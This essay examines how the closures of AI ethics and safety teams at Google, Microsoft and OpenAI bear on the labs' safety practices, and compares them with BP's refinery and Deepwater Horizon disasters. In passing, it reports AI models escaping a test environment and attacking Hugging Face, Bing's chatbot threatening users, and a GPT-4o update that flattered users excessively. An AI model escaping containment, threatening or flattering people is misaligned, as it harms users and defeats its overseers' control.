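Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell co-led the Ethical AI team in Google's research division. The team studied bias and other product harms, published papers and advised colleagues, but it could not stop a launch. Its most lasting contribution was the model card, a short document describing what a model is for and how well it works for different groups of people. Gebru and Mitchell co-wrote the 2019 paper that proposed model cards, and the system cards that AI labs publish today developed from them.

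Late in 2020 Gebru, Mitchell and several co-authors wrote a paper about the dangers of large language models, including the energy used to train them and the prejudices they pick up from internet text. Google's managers told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google employees. She replied with conditions and said she would agree on a date to leave if Google did not meet them. Google told her it accepted her resignation, effective immediately. Gebru says Google fired her, and Frimpong (2026) also calls it a dismissal in *Ethics Suppression in AI Development*.

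Jeff Dean, who ran Google's AI research, told staff that the paper ignored relevant studies and that Gebru had submitted it for internal review only a day before it was due. Colleagues answered that Google regularly approved papers on such short notice. In February 2021 Google fired Mitchell too, saying she had copied confidential files out of the company. She had reportedly been searching her own messages for evidence that managers had mistreated Gebru.

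The team itself continued, and that same month Google put Marian Croak, one of its engineering executives, in charge of responsible AI research. Several other senior people left because of the dispute, according to Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams*. The episode is evidence of how Google treated employees who criticised a technology it was developing. It is weaker evidence of how Google checks its models, because the team was never responsible for approving them for release.

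Google DeepMind, which builds Google's Gemini models, has a history partly separate from Google's. DeepMind started in London in 2010. Google bought it in 2014 but let it run largely on its own until April 2023, when Google merged it with Google Brain, the company's main in-house AI research group. Demis Hassabis, a founder of DeepMind, runs the combined lab, but many of its researchers came from Google's side of the merger, and Dean became chief scientist.

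The lab published its first safety framework, the Frontier Safety Framework, in May 2024. It lists "critical capability levels", the points at which a model could do severe harm unless the lab takes extra precautions. The lab aims to test models often enough to get a warning before one reaches such a level. The first version covered biological threats, cyberattacks, a model's ability to act on its own and its ability to do AI research. By September 2025 the lab had added the risks that models might manipulate people's beliefs on a large scale or undermine their operators' control.

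The framework was vaguer about who could stop a release. The February 2025 version listed three internal councils as examples of bodies that might approve the lab's response to a worrying result, but it did not specify which would make the final decision.

The lab has been less reliable about publishing system cards. It released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, without a card in March 2025 and published a six-page one about three weeks later. Google described the March release as experimental. That August, 60 British parliamentarians accused the lab of breaking promises about openness that it had made at the Seoul summit. The lab did better with Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, publishing a card and a separate report on its catastrophic-risk tests that month.

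There is little reason to attribute the late card to the dismissals four years earlier, even though Google's own researchers had invented the model card. Late cards are common. xAI was late with its card for Grok 4, and Meta was late with its reports on the first Muse Spark. Competition to release models quickly is enough to explain all three delays.

YouTube has a much longer trust and safety record than the lab, and for some years that record improved. Its own version of prevalence fell from 0.63–0.72% of views at the end of 2017 to 0.16–0.18% at the end of 2020, after large advertisers whose advertisements had run next to extremist videos boycotted the site. More recently YouTube has loosened its rules. In June 2023 it stopped removing false claims that fraud had decided past US presidential elections. The New York Times reported that in December 2024 YouTube told reviewers to leave up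 some videos of public interest if no more than half of the content broke its rules, up from a quarter.

Little of this applies directly to Google DeepMind. YouTube has its own chief executive, and its reviewers do not test whether Gemini can help someone make a weapon. But YouTube has built the lab's video generator, Veo, into its short-video feature, so its moderation record may indicate how strictly Google will moderate AI-made videos there. The record is a poor guide to how the lab will handle catastrophic risks, because YouTube improved largely under pressure from advertisers, who have little reason to ask about a lab's tests for biological risks.

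### Microsoft: the team that went and the office that stayed

Microsoft's Ethics and Society team had about 30 members at its peak in 2020, including engineers, designers and philosophers. A separate Office of Responsible AI writes the company's rules on AI, and the team's job was to apply those rules to products. A former employee told Platformer that colleagues would read the office's principles and not know how they applied. The team designed a role-playing game to help designers imagine what might go wrong, and by 2022 it was studying the risks of adding OpenAI's models to Microsoft's products. Its members could advise product managers, who made the decisions.

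A 2022 memo gives some idea of how much Microsoft heeded the team's advice. In it, the team warned that Bing Image Creator, which used OpenAI's DALL-E model, could imitate artists so closely that people could hardly tell its images from the originals. The team proposed blocking the names of living artists in prompts and creating a marketplace where users who searched for an artist could buy that artist's work. Employees say Microsoft adopted neither idea before launching the tool in several countries. Microsoft says it modified the tool before launch to address the memo's concerns. These accounts could both be true if Microsoft made smaller changes than the team had asked for.

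In October 2022 Microsoft reduced the team to about seven people and moved most of the others elsewhere in the company. John Montgomery, a corporate vice president for AI, explained the decision in a meeting, according to audio obtained by Platformer. He said the chief executive and the chief technology officer were pressing hard to get OpenAI's newest models to customers "at a very high speed". When an employee asked him to reconsider, he declined, but said the team was not going away and would put more of its energy into individual product teams. The remaining members learned on a call with Montgomery on 6 March 2023 that Microsoft was eliminating the team.

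Microsoft explained the layoffs by saying that the team's work had spread through the company. It praised the team's "trailblazing work" in a statement to Platformer, which Meyer (2023) also quotes in *Microsoft's A.I. ethics layoffs send a worrying signal*. It told Gizmodo that it had expanded the Office of Responsible AI, according to 80 Level's *Microsoft has reportedly laid off the entire ethical AI team*.

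Figures Microsoft published later partly support this. In May 2023 its president, Brad Smith, wrote that nearly 350 people worked on responsible AI, just over a third of them full time. A year later the company reported more than 400, over half of them full time. The seven people it laid off were about 2% of the earlier total. But Microsoft decides whom to count. A product manager who spends part of the week on safety paperwork is also a poor substitute for someone whose whole job was to find problems.

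Microsoft's launch of the Bing chatbot on 7 February 2023, four weeks before it closed the team, tested the new arrangement. Within days the chatbot had threatened some users, and it told a New York Times columnist that it loved him and that he should leave his wife. On 17 February Microsoft limited conversations to five questions each, saying that long chats confused the model. It also said it had not fully foreseen people using the chatbot for entertainment. Yet in November 2022 a user in an earlier trial had complained on Microsoft's support forum about similar hostility from the chatbot.

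The closure cannot have caused this failure, because the team's seven remaining members were still there when the chatbot launched. The October cut could have contributed, but more likely the rush to get OpenAI's models to customers caused both the cut and the launch of an under-tested chatbot. Microsoft stood to gain a lot by hurrying. It had told investors that every percentage point of the search market it took from Google would bring in $2 billion a year.

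Microsoft and OpenAI also had a joint board that was supposed to approve releases of OpenAI's most advanced models. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that Microsoft had tested an unreleased version of GPT-4 in India in 2022 without the board's approval. If the report is right, product staff could easily bypass a board with formal authority over them, and that mattered more than the closing of an advisory team.

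Microsoft's later conduct was uneven. In March 2024, company engineer Shane Jones complained to the Federal Trade Commission that Microsoft's image generator, by then called Copilot Designer, produced violent and sexual images. He said Microsoft had refused his request to withdraw it. Three months later, Microsoft postponed Recall, a feature that takes regular screenshots so that users can search what they have seen. Outside security researchers had shown how easily someone could steal the screenshots.

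There is less evidence about catastrophic risks. Microsoft published a safety framework in February 2025, but for years its main AI products ran on OpenAI's models, so OpenAI did much of the important testing.

### OpenAI: three teams in 21 months

OpenAI announced its Superalignment team in July 2023, led by Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of the company. Its job was to find ways to control AI systems much more intelligent than people. OpenAI promised the team a fifth of the computing power the company had already secured, over four years. The team did research and had no say over releases.

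Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported that OpenAI never came close to providing the fifth of its computing power it had promised the team. OpenAI said it was integrating the work more deeply into its research, and *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team* (2026) records that other research units absorbed the work. John Schulman, another co-founder, took charge of alignment research and left for Anthropic three months later.

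The AGI Readiness team advised OpenAI on whether it and the world were ready for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most work as well as people. Its head, Miles Brundage, left in October 2024 and wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other leading lab was ready. He said he wanted to publish more freely and be more independent, and he did not describe the team's closure as an attempt to silence it. OpenAI moved the team's economists under its new chief economist and spread the rest across other teams. Some projects went to Mission Alignment, a group it had created the month before.

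OpenAI also disbanded its short-lived Mission Alignment team. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported in February 2026 that the company had transferred the team's seven staff and given its leader, Josh Achiam, the title of "chief futurist". *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team* describes the group as a technical safety team that made sure AI systems followed human intent. But OpenAI called it "a support function" that helped employees and the public understand the company's mission, according to Data Phoenix's *OpenAI names Josh Achiam its chief futurist*.

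OpenAI's description of Mission Alignment is more plausible, since Platformer also reports that the team existed to promote the company's mission. If so, we can learn almost nothing from its closure about how OpenAI tests models. OpenAI called the closure routine reorganisation and said the team's seven members would do similar work elsewhere, but didn't say where. Any projects that Mission Alignment had inherited from AGI Readiness had by then lost the team responsible for them twice in 16 months.

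A later dispute over OpenAI's Preparedness team matters more, because that team tested the company's models for catastrophic risks. The team had already changed leaders repeatedly. OpenAI moved the team's first head, Aleksander Mądry, to other work in July 2024. Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, who had earlier run Facebook's Responsible AI team, then led it for less than a year.

In July 2026 OpenAI put all its safety teams under Mia Glaese, a vice president of research and safety, while its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, prepared to leave. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, counts this as the second time in under two years that OpenAI had placed safety under a research leader. The Financial Times then reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of the month. Weeks earlier, OpenAI's models had escaped a test environment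 and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

OpenAI denies disbanding the team, but *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) shows that the two accounts differ less than they seem to. In both, separate senior people handle cyber and biological risks. OpenAI adds that these leaders, and another for AI that improves itself, all report to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. Nobody appears to have lost a job. The disagreement is largely about whether this arrangement still counts as a team.

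Constantin mainly worries that no single team now monitors all the risks. This is reasonable, because some risks span more than one subject. A model that breaks out of a test and hacks another company is both a cyber risk and a failure of control. But the escape happened before the reported reorganisation, when a single team was supposedly watching for both.

David Robinson, who says he led the writing of the safety reports for OpenAI's major launches, resigned in October 2026 after three and a half years. In The Atlantic he called the company's culture "broken". He argued that OpenAI finds problems by releasing products and then improving their safeguards, and that this approach guarantees occasional failures, which grow as the systems become more capable. This criticism would apply however OpenAI arranged its teams. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture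 Is Broken'* (2026) describes the essay and OpenAI's reply that it continues to improve its safety measures.

OpenAI delayed a release for safety testing even after it had dissolved its Superalignment and AGI Readiness teams. In July 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, postponed a downloadable model to allow more safety tests, noting that the company could not take the weights back after release. OpenAI released the model that August.

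OpenAI was less careful that April with an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. It released the update because users in trials liked it, although some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI withdrew the update within days because the model flattered people excessively. Like Meta, OpenAI took more care over a catastrophic risk than over a product harm that made its chatbot more popular.

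### What the people doing this work report

Interviews with ethics staff suggest that weak ethics teams are normal. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) draws on interviews with 25 people, most of them current or former AI ethics staff at technology companies. Some belonged to trust and safety teams. Ethics staff found that colleagues usually welcomed them but then did little. Product managers controlled the time and money, and resisted anything that might delay a launch. Companies rewarded staff for increasing revenue or user numbers, while ethics staff could seldom prove with figures that a safeguard was worthwhile.

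Frequent reorganisation made this worse. Staff without authority had to know whom to persuade, and a new structure could undo months spent building those relationships. One intern had three bosses in three months. A man whom Ali and colleagues call Dave left a company where he had started the AI ethics work. He feared that if something went wrong close to a launch, he would have to be the whistleblower, with no protection.

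These conditions are a form of decoupling, in which a company keeps a policy but makes decisions without regard to it. By contrast, a director at one large company said that small teams could not audit every product and that his own launches already went through reviews. He added that his company was well managed, so ethical problems rarely came up. Ali and colleagues note that academics had repeatedly criticised the company's algorithms for racial bias.

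Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer (2024) interviewed 26 people at eight companies between February and July 2023 for *Minimum Viable Ethics*. Half worked for social media companies. The interviewees had far more control over measuring harms than over fixing them, because measuring doesn't interfere with anyone's work, while a fix may delay a product or make it less profitable. One scientist, whose company had well-defined ethics guidelines and release procedures, was brought in three months before a major launch and recalled the message as "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think".

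Formal procedures helped at companies that required a review before release. Product teams expected the review and thought about harms earlier, and ethics staff could insist on essential changes. Several of the staff did not want to make the final decision. They saw their job as supplying good information, and thought product managers were better placed to weigh it against cost and usefulness.

According to the study, ethics staff in these conditions get results when they can present a problem as a legal risk, a product defect or a looming crisis, and they struggle with harms that fit none of these descriptions. For example, the Microsoft staff who wrote the memo on Bing Image Creator cared about artists' livelihoods, but they argued that complaints could damage the company's brand.

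In such a system, the risk of bioweapons could get more or less attention than harm to artists. A company has legal and commercial reasons to avoid helping a terrorist. But Ahlawat and colleagues also found that product leaders discounted speculative harms, and a catastrophe that has never happened is highly speculative.

People who agree to an interview may not be typical. Ali and colleagues approached more than 150 people, and many refused, some because of confidentiality agreements. Staff with a grievance may be more willing to talk, but those with the worst experiences may be the ones who signed such agreements. Neither study can show whether companies with stronger ethics teams release safer products.

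*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) covers 161 studies, of which 106 used interviews and only two ran controlled experiments, so the wider research probably cannot settle that question either. The review does find progress since the early studies, in which staff tested for unfairness informally or after a scandal, and some were told to respond to "public calamities" instead of looking for bias. Studies from 2023 onwards more often describe specialist jobs, regular tests and written records, though training and support from managers remain uneven.

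This paper is the best evidence that the closures did not end responsible AI work, which became more professional in the same years that Microsoft, Meta and Twitter cut their teams. Five of the nine authors work at Microsoft Research, so they are well placed to observe industry practice, but their employer has an interest in what they conclude. The tasks that researchers studied most were testing for fairness, explaining models' decisions and keeping records, and improvement in these is weak evidence of whether a lab will hold back a dangerous model.

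### The idea of "ethics suppression"

Frimpong uses the term "ethics suppression" for cases where a company keeps its ethics procedures but they stop influencing decisions. In his account, competition shortens deadlines, so reviewers have less time. Responsibility is divided among engineers, lawyers and policy staff, and nobody has enough authority to force a change. The company may still publish sincere principles, unlike in ethics washing, where a company adopts principles mainly to look good.

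The idea closely fits Montgomery's explanation at Microsoft. He did not dismiss the team's concerns, and he blamed pressure from above to release OpenAI's models quickly. It also means ethics staff could regain influence, since Frimpong expects their influence to rise and fall with competition, leadership and regulation.

Frimpong's evidence is much weaker than his idea. He compared Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft using only public documents, which he alone interpreted. He acknowledges that such documents do not reveal what companies discuss in private. He also chose companies that were under strong competitive pressure and already had documented controversies. Without companies that lacked that pressure or avoided controversy for comparison, his study cannot show that the pressure caused the controversies.

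Some of the citations are also too old for the claims they support. Frimpong relies partly on a 2018 source to discuss the risks of Meta's Llama models, which first appeared in 2023. His case study of Microsoft finds less visible evidence of conflict than at Google or OpenAI. It does not discuss the Ethics and Society team, although Platformer had published its managers' recorded remarks. He still concludes that Microsoft shows how ethics suppression can threaten a well-governed company. His theory is hard to disprove because he counts both open conflict and its absence as support.

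### Warning or reorganisation?

Much of the evidence favours the companies' explanation that they were reorganising, as technology companies often do. None of the teams could stop a release. Most of the staff kept their jobs or left by choice, and some may have become more useful. Ali and colleagues found that ethics advice works best early in a product's design, which supports Meta's case for placing advisers with its engineers.

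| Team | Main concern | What happened to its people | Who took over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Ethical AI | Product harms | Google forced out both leaders; others left | A new head of responsible AI research |
| Microsoft Ethics and Society | Product harms | Most transferred; Microsoft laid off about seven | Product teams and the Office of Responsible AI |
| OpenAI Superalignment | Loss of control | Both leaders resigned | Other research teams |
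| OpenAI AGI Readiness | Preparing for AGI | Its head resigned; others transferred | Several teams, including Mission Alignment |
| OpenAI Mission Alignment | Explaining OpenAI's mission | All seven transferred | Undisclosed |

Counting closures also penalises companies that set up ethics teams, since only they can close one. Twitter's dismissal of its ethics team made headlines. xAI had no comparable team to dissolve, so it would look better than Microsoft on a simple count of closures.

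Closures are also too common to distinguish one lab from another. Google, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI have all broken up an ethics or safety team or lost its leaders, but they test and release models quite differently.

Still, a reorganisation can do unintended damage. It can put advisers under managers whose job is to ship products, as happened at Meta, and it breaks the contacts that Ali and colleagues found so important. Companies' reassurances are also not always reliable. Montgomery told his staff that their team was evolving, but five months later it no longer existed.

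How a team ends can be more revealing than the fact that it ended. Google's dismissal of Gebru followed a dispute over a critical paper, and Leike said publicly that his team could not get what it needed. Brundage made no such complaint. Resignations in protest deserve more weight than a reorganisation because people who resign give up pay and influence, though they may also be bitter or have another job waiting.

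A better test is whether anyone kept the power to delay a release. For *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2021) interviewed 26 people who worked on responsible AI and discussed the early results at a workshop. Participants recommended that people at several levels of a company should be able to veto a product. Rumman Chowdhury, a co-author, later led the Twitter ethics team that Musk dismissed.

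In September 2024, OpenAI gave a committee of its board formal authority to delay a launch until the company had dealt with safety concerns, and none of the three closures removed that power. Google DeepMind's list of councils is less reassuring because it doesn't show who makes the final decision. Microsoft had a joint board with OpenAI but reportedly went ahead with a test before getting the board's approval.

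An outsider should therefore look for a launch that the company postponed, and find out why. OpenAI's delay of its downloadable model is stronger evidence than Microsoft's delay of Recall, because Altman acted before the model was public, whereas Microsoft was responding to outside criticism. But a short delay that does the company little harm is weak evidence of what it would do if a rival were about to overtake it.

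It also matters whether the staff and budget survived. Headcounts are easy to inflate, so the most useful evidence is the number of people working on safety full time before and after the change, and whether they still report to someone who can raise problems with the company's leaders. For research on advanced models, computing power matters as much as salaries. If Leike and Fortune are right, Superalignment was short of computing power before it closed. Outsiders could not have known this, because OpenAI had publicly promised the team a fifth of its computing power but did not publish how much the team received.

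## BP: a good record on small accidents that did not predict large ones

No AI lab has yet caused a catastrophe, so the labs' histories cannot show whether a company that handles everyday harms well will also prevent very large ones. The oil industry has a long enough history of both small and large accidents to compare the two. BP reported good injury figures at its Texas City refinery before an explosion there killed 15 people in 2005. It also reported good figures in the Gulf of Mexico for the year before the 2010 Deepwater Horizon disaster. Official investigators later read the company's internal documents on both accidents.

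### The explosion at Texas City

On 23 March 2005, workers at Texas City were restarting a unit that makes ingredients for petrol. They pumped flammable liquid into a 170-foot tower for more than three hours without letting any out, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates chemical accidents. The control system showed about 8 feet of liquid when the true level was 158 feet, and a separate alarm failed. The liquid overflowed, forced open the relief valves and shot out of a vent stack that had no flare to burn it off. An idling pickup truck probably ignited the vapour. The explosion killed 15 people, all in or near temporary office trailers that BP had placed as close as 121 feet to the equipment, and injured about 180 others.

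In July 2004, the refinery's managers had told BP's head of refining that their injury rate was the "best ever". The rate counts injuries and illnesses per 100 full-time workers a year and leaves out deaths, so the refinery's three accidental deaths in 2004 did not affect it. It was also the only safety measure in the staff bonus scheme. It determined 10% of the payout, while cost targets determined half. On 17 March 2005, six days before the explosion, the refinery's leader told supervisors that the year's safety performance so far might be the best ever.

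BP's executives and the federal regulator, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), also relied on injury rates. A BP vice president said executives had considered intervening at Texas City but held back because injury rates had improved. OSHA focused its inspections nationwide on workplaces with high injury rates and paid less attention to rare, large accidents.

### Personal safety and process safety

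At the board's urging, BP appointed an independent panel to examine safety at its five American refineries. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007) is usually called the Baker panel after its chairman, the former Secretary of State James Baker. Its report depends on a distinction between two kinds of safety:

- **Personal safety** means preventing accidents such as slips, falls and vehicle collisions, which usually hurt one worker at a time. The protections are fairly simple, such as training, machine guards and protective clothing.
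- **Process safety** means keeping dangerous materials and energy contained. It depends on the design of the plant, inspections, maintenance, alarms and the competence of the people running it.

A company can be good at personal safety and bad at process safety. Safety glasses protect workers' eyes, for example, but don't prevent them from overfilling a tower. The Baker panel thought that both kinds of accident usually result from weak management systems, but that a good system for personal safety did not guarantee a good one for process safety. It concluded that BP's injury rates were "not predictive" of process safety at the five refineries, and that relying on them had given the company false confidence.

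The panel's finding was an expert judgement based on site visits, interviews, a staff survey and technical reviews. Five refineries are too few for a convincing statistical test. The panel accepted that BP had improved personal safety, so the low injury rates were at least partly real. They may still have been somewhat too low, since according to Texas City's own safety plan for 2005, staff were not reporting every incident because they feared the consequences.

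### Why a quiet history proves little

Small accidents are much easier to manage by counting than large ones because they happen more often. Suppose one plant averages ten minor injuries a month and another averages five. Over a year they would have about 120 and 60, and chance would typically shift those totals by only about 11 and 8. A manager could tell within a year which plant had the higher injury rate, and could see fairly soon whether a new safety programme was working.

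Now suppose that the first plant also has a 3% chance each year of a disastrous explosion, and the second a 0.1% chance. The probability that the more dangerous plant goes 30 years without an explosion is:

0.97^30 ≈ 40%

For the safer plant, it is:

0.999^30 ≈ 97%

An inspector who visits one of these plants without knowing which it is, and thinks each equally likely, learns only that it has had 30 quiet years. The probability that it is the dangerous one is still:

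0.40 / (0.40 + 0.97) ≈ 29%

Thirty years of evidence have reduced the inspector's suspicion only from 50% to 29%. Even a plant with a 9.5% risk of disaster each year would have a one in 20 chance of going 30 years without one.

Real plants are harder to judge, because the calculation assumes that the risk stays the same. At Texas City, maintenance spending fell by 41% during the 1990s, first under Amoco, which owned the refinery until merging with BP, so quiet years before the cuts are weak evidence of the risk after them.

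The inspector could learn more by counting frequent problems that can lead to a disaster, such as leaks or overdue equipment inspections. The Baker panel recommended measures of this kind, though it noted that equipment can fail even when every inspection is up to date.

### From the refinery to the Gulf of Mexico

On 20 April 2010, the crew of the Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig about 50 miles off Louisiana, was plugging an oil well called Macondo so that BP could return to it later. BP had designed the well, and a contractor, Transocean, owned and operated the rig. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Drilling Rig Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2016), the cement at the bottom failed to seal the well, but staff of both companies misread a pressure test and believed the well was sealed. The crew then removed the heavy drilling mud that was holding the oil and gas down.

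Oil and gas flowed up the well for almost an hour before anyone noticed. By the time the crew closed the blowout preventer, a set of emergency seals on the seabed, some of the oil and gas had already passed it. The explosions and fire killed 11 people and seriously injured 17, and about 4 million barrels of oil and gas escaped.

BP's 2009 safety figures for the Gulf showed no deaths, no BP employees missing work because of injury and no overdue actions from safety audits. But BP had entered no numbers for overdue equipment inspections or for completed assessments of major accident risks. It also did not count kicks, which are unplanned flows of oil or gas into a well, although kicks had occurred on several Transocean rigs working for BP.

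| | Texas City, 2005 | Gulf of Mexico drilling, 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| **Recurred** | | |
| Safety targets for managers | Mostly injuries, no process safety | Mostly injuries, no process safety |
| Pressure on costs | 25% cut planned for 2005, partly reversed | About 10% off the 2009 operating budget |
| **Differed** | | |
| Actions from safety audits | Often overdue | None recorded as overdue |
| Who ran the equipment | BP | Transocean |
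| Physical causes | Overfilled tower, broken instruments | Failed cement, misread test |

BP had tried to learn from the 2005 refinery explosion at Texas City. Its main remedy was a new management system that covered both kinds of safety, which it began introducing widely in 2008. By 2009 it described the system as 80% in place across the company. But according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, the system was only just reaching the Gulf drilling division when BP planned Macondo. The planners assessed the well's risks with an older tool meant to make drilling more efficient. It treated a risk as anything that might affect the well's objectives, including its cost and schedule. A sincere reform in one division is therefore weak evidence of how another division works today.

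Cheryl MacKenzie, one of the board's investigators, saw an "eerie resemblance" between the two disasters, according to Safety+Health's *CSB*. Transocean had similar bad habits of its own, so the resemblance does not prove that they spread from BP's refineries to its drillers. Transocean required everyone on its rigs to hand in a card each day recording safe or unsafe behaviour, which was better suited to spotting missing safety glasses than a failing barrier deep in a well. In 2004, Transocean rated a blowout on the Deepwater Horizon as unlikely because the rig had never had one. But the rig had been in service for only about three years, and even with a 10% yearly risk of a blowout, it would have had a 73% chance of avoiding one over that time.

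The problem extended beyond the oil industry. The Department of Energy (2007), which oversees American nuclear weapons sites, warned its contractors that they had faced safety conditions similar to those that led to Texas City. If most companies in dangerous industries relied too heavily on injury rates, we would expect both BP accidents to involve that mistake, whether or not anything carried over within the company.

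An internal audit is better evidence that the weakness was company-wide. In 2004, six years before Deepwater Horizon, BP's auditors reviewed safety audits of 35 business units. Some of these units were in exploration and production, the side of the company that drills wells. The auditors found that business units did not understand or address major hazards and widely tolerated breaches of basic safety rules. Poor leadership was the most common problem, appearing in 28 of the 35 units.

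Even so, the Baker panel found that each refinery had its own safety culture, though all were under the same management. Staff at Cherry Point, in Washington state, worked in a very open and trusting atmosphere, which BP had not achieved at Texas City or at its refineries in Ohio and Indiana. The panel found complacency about serious risks at all five refineries. A company's overall record can hide differences like these. BP's executives had trouble seeing them too, because BP combined refinery figures as they moved up the company.

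### The warnings in the rest of the record

The BP case can also be read another way, because Texas City's injury rate was good but its record as a whole was terrible. Twenty-three people had died at the refinery in the 30 years before the explosion. A 2002 internal study counted more than 80 releases of flammable material in two years and warned of a major accident. Between 2002 and 2004, leaks and similar incidents rose from 399 to 607 a year. In January 2005, consultants who had surveyed 1,080 employees reported an "exceptional degree of fear of catastrophic incidents". The refinery's safety plan, dated eight days before the explosion, warned that the site would probably kill someone within 12 to 18 months.

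On this reading, the record predicted the disaster well, but BP's executives were looking at the wrong part of it. One objection is that investigators who know a refinery exploded will look for warnings, and they could probably find worried workers and postponed repairs at refineries that never exploded.

But some of the evidence from before the explosion compared Texas City with other plants. In 2004 the refinery ranked last of 29 on the Gulf Coast for mechanical availability, the share of time that equipment is fit to run, and 79th of 82 in the country. Experienced contractors told the consultants about hazards that they did not see at neighbouring plants. An outsider with this information could reasonably have placed Texas City among the most dangerous refineries in America. The ranking alone could not have singled it out, since three refineries ranked lower.

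The evidence on cost cuts is more ambiguous. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board blamed years of underinvestment by Amoco and then BP, but the Baker panel did not find enough evidence to decide whether BP had ever deliberately withheld money from safety. Texas City's maintenance spending rose by a third in 2003 and 2004, although much of the increase paid for breakdowns. Total maintenance spending can therefore be a misleading measure of safety, because a plant that neglects prevention may later have to spend more on repairs.

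BP's response to bad news is more revealing. By the end of 2004, Texas City had completed only 33% of the actions recommended by its process safety investigations. Its completion rate for all process safety actions had fallen from 95% in 2002 to 79%, and the manager responsible noted that the decline came after BP removed that measure from the bonus formula. Managers responded to the deaths in 2004 mainly with a campaign to make workers follow the rules.

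The refinery's leader commissioned the survey, accepted its findings and asked his superiors to restore the money they planned to cut for 2005. They restored less than half of it. Local managers were willing to ask for bad news, but their superiors decided whether there would be money to act on it.

Most of this evidence was secret at the time. Outsiders in 2004 could see the deaths and fires, and they could read the British safety regulator's report on accidents in 2000 at BP's Grangemouth refinery in Scotland. In that report, the regulator had already told the company that injury rates were not a reliable guide to major accidents. Outsiders therefore had good reason to distrust BP's headline injury rate, but they could not tell how badly Texas City had deteriorated.

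In 2007, three years before Macondo, official reports disclosed much more. Anyone assessing BP's drilling operations could then have asked whether the reforms had reached them. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board had recommended that OSHA make companies review the safety effects of reorganisations, staff reductions and budget cuts. The board's *The 20th Anniversary of the 2005 Fatal BP America Refinery Explosion* still listed that recommendation as open in March 2025.

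### Reading a platform's record in the same way

A platform's prevalence figure resembles BP's injury rate. It measures frequent harms, and a company can reduce those harms without getting better at preventing rare disasters. A low figure for nudity on Facebook has no obvious connection with how Meta tests its AI models for bioweapons risk. An outsider may learn more from how a platform handles internal warnings. When Meta's child-safety staff objected to romantic chatbots, for example, the important question was whether anyone with authority over the product would act on the objection. Someone who overrules safety staff about one product may do the same with another.

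The BP case is a reason not to trust a good record on small harms, but it does not show that a bad record is uninformative. Most criticism of X and Meta concerns bad records, and a company that neglects harms it can easily see may well neglect others too. The prevalence of harmful content may also reflect management more than an injury rate does, because many workplace injuries depend partly on what an individual worker does, while a platform's owner controls both its rules and its ranking software.

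People also know more about what leads to a disaster at a refinery than at an AI lab. Engineers have studied hundreds of major industrial accidents and know that leaks and neglected equipment often come before explosions. At an AI lab, the closest equivalent to a leak may be a model escaping its test environment, as OpenAI's models did in 2026. Nobody knows how many such escapes to expect before a catastrophe, or whether there would be any.

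## Research on whether conduct carries over within a firm

BP's refineries and drilling crews may have shared a weakness because the same executives ran both, or because most oil companies had it, and we cannot tell which from BP's history alone. Sociologists and psychologists have proposed several reasons why an organisation's habits last, and accounting researchers have examined thousands of companies to see whether those that break one kind of law also break others. Most of this work concerns factories, spacecraft and payrolls, but it gives some idea of how strongly conduct usually carries over within a firm and what interrupts it.

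### Four explanations of why habits last

The standard account of company culture comes from the MIT psychologist Schein (1983). In *Organizational Culture*, he defined culture as the basic assumptions that a group has learned while solving its problems and that it teaches new members as the correct way to think. A belief becomes an assumption when acting on it solves the problem so many times that people forget they ever had a choice.

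Outsiders mostly see what Schein calls artifacts, such as offices, dress and published documents. A safety framework on a lab's website is an artifact. Artifacts are easy to collect but hard to interpret, because they do not show why people behave as they do.

Schein thought that a group drops a method of solving a problem when it stops working, but that a habit adopted to avoid something painful can continue after the danger has passed, because nobody wants to test whether the danger is still there. A company that was once hurt by a leaked study of its own product might go on discouraging such studies for years.

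In Schein's theory, culture belongs to a group with a shared history, and a new group starts with the assumptions that its founders, leaders and members bring. A new lab therefore does not automatically absorb the culture of the firm around it. The theory fits xAI, where Musk brought his dislike of restrictions, and Meta, where people from Scale AI brought their testing methods. But it fits both cases too easily, because it does not specify whose assumptions the group will adopt when an owner and his new staff disagree.

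The sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe put more weight on when an organisation was founded. In a 1965 essay he observed that industries dating from before the factory age, such as construction, still organised their work differently from later ones. Founders use the methods and staff available at the time, and their arrangements survive because they work well enough, people come to depend on them, or no competitor forces a change. Later researchers called this imprinting.

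Imprinting implies that a lab's own founding will shape its conduct more than its parent's founding does. Google DeepMind would then still resemble the research company that started in London in 2010 more than it resembles YouTube. xAI started behind its competitors, so it would keep spending little on safety staff even after it could afford more. Stinchcombe also argued that new organisations fail more often than old ones because their members have to learn their jobs and learn to trust strangers. Some of xAI's mistakes could happen because it is new and have nothing to do with X.

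John Meyer and Brian Rowan explained in 1977 why organisations often have rules they do not follow. Regulators, investors and customers trust an organisation that has the expected departments and policies, so managers adopt them. When the policies get in the way of the work, managers keep them but avoid checking too closely whether anyone complies. Schools, for example, carefully check teachers' certificates but seldom look at what happens in the classroom. Ethics staff at technology companies described this same decoupling.

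If Meyer and Rowan are right, a new lab will publish a safety framework once the leading labs have done so, whatever its parent company's trust and safety record. Careful and careless labs will then have similar frameworks, so an outsider would have to compare their decisions.

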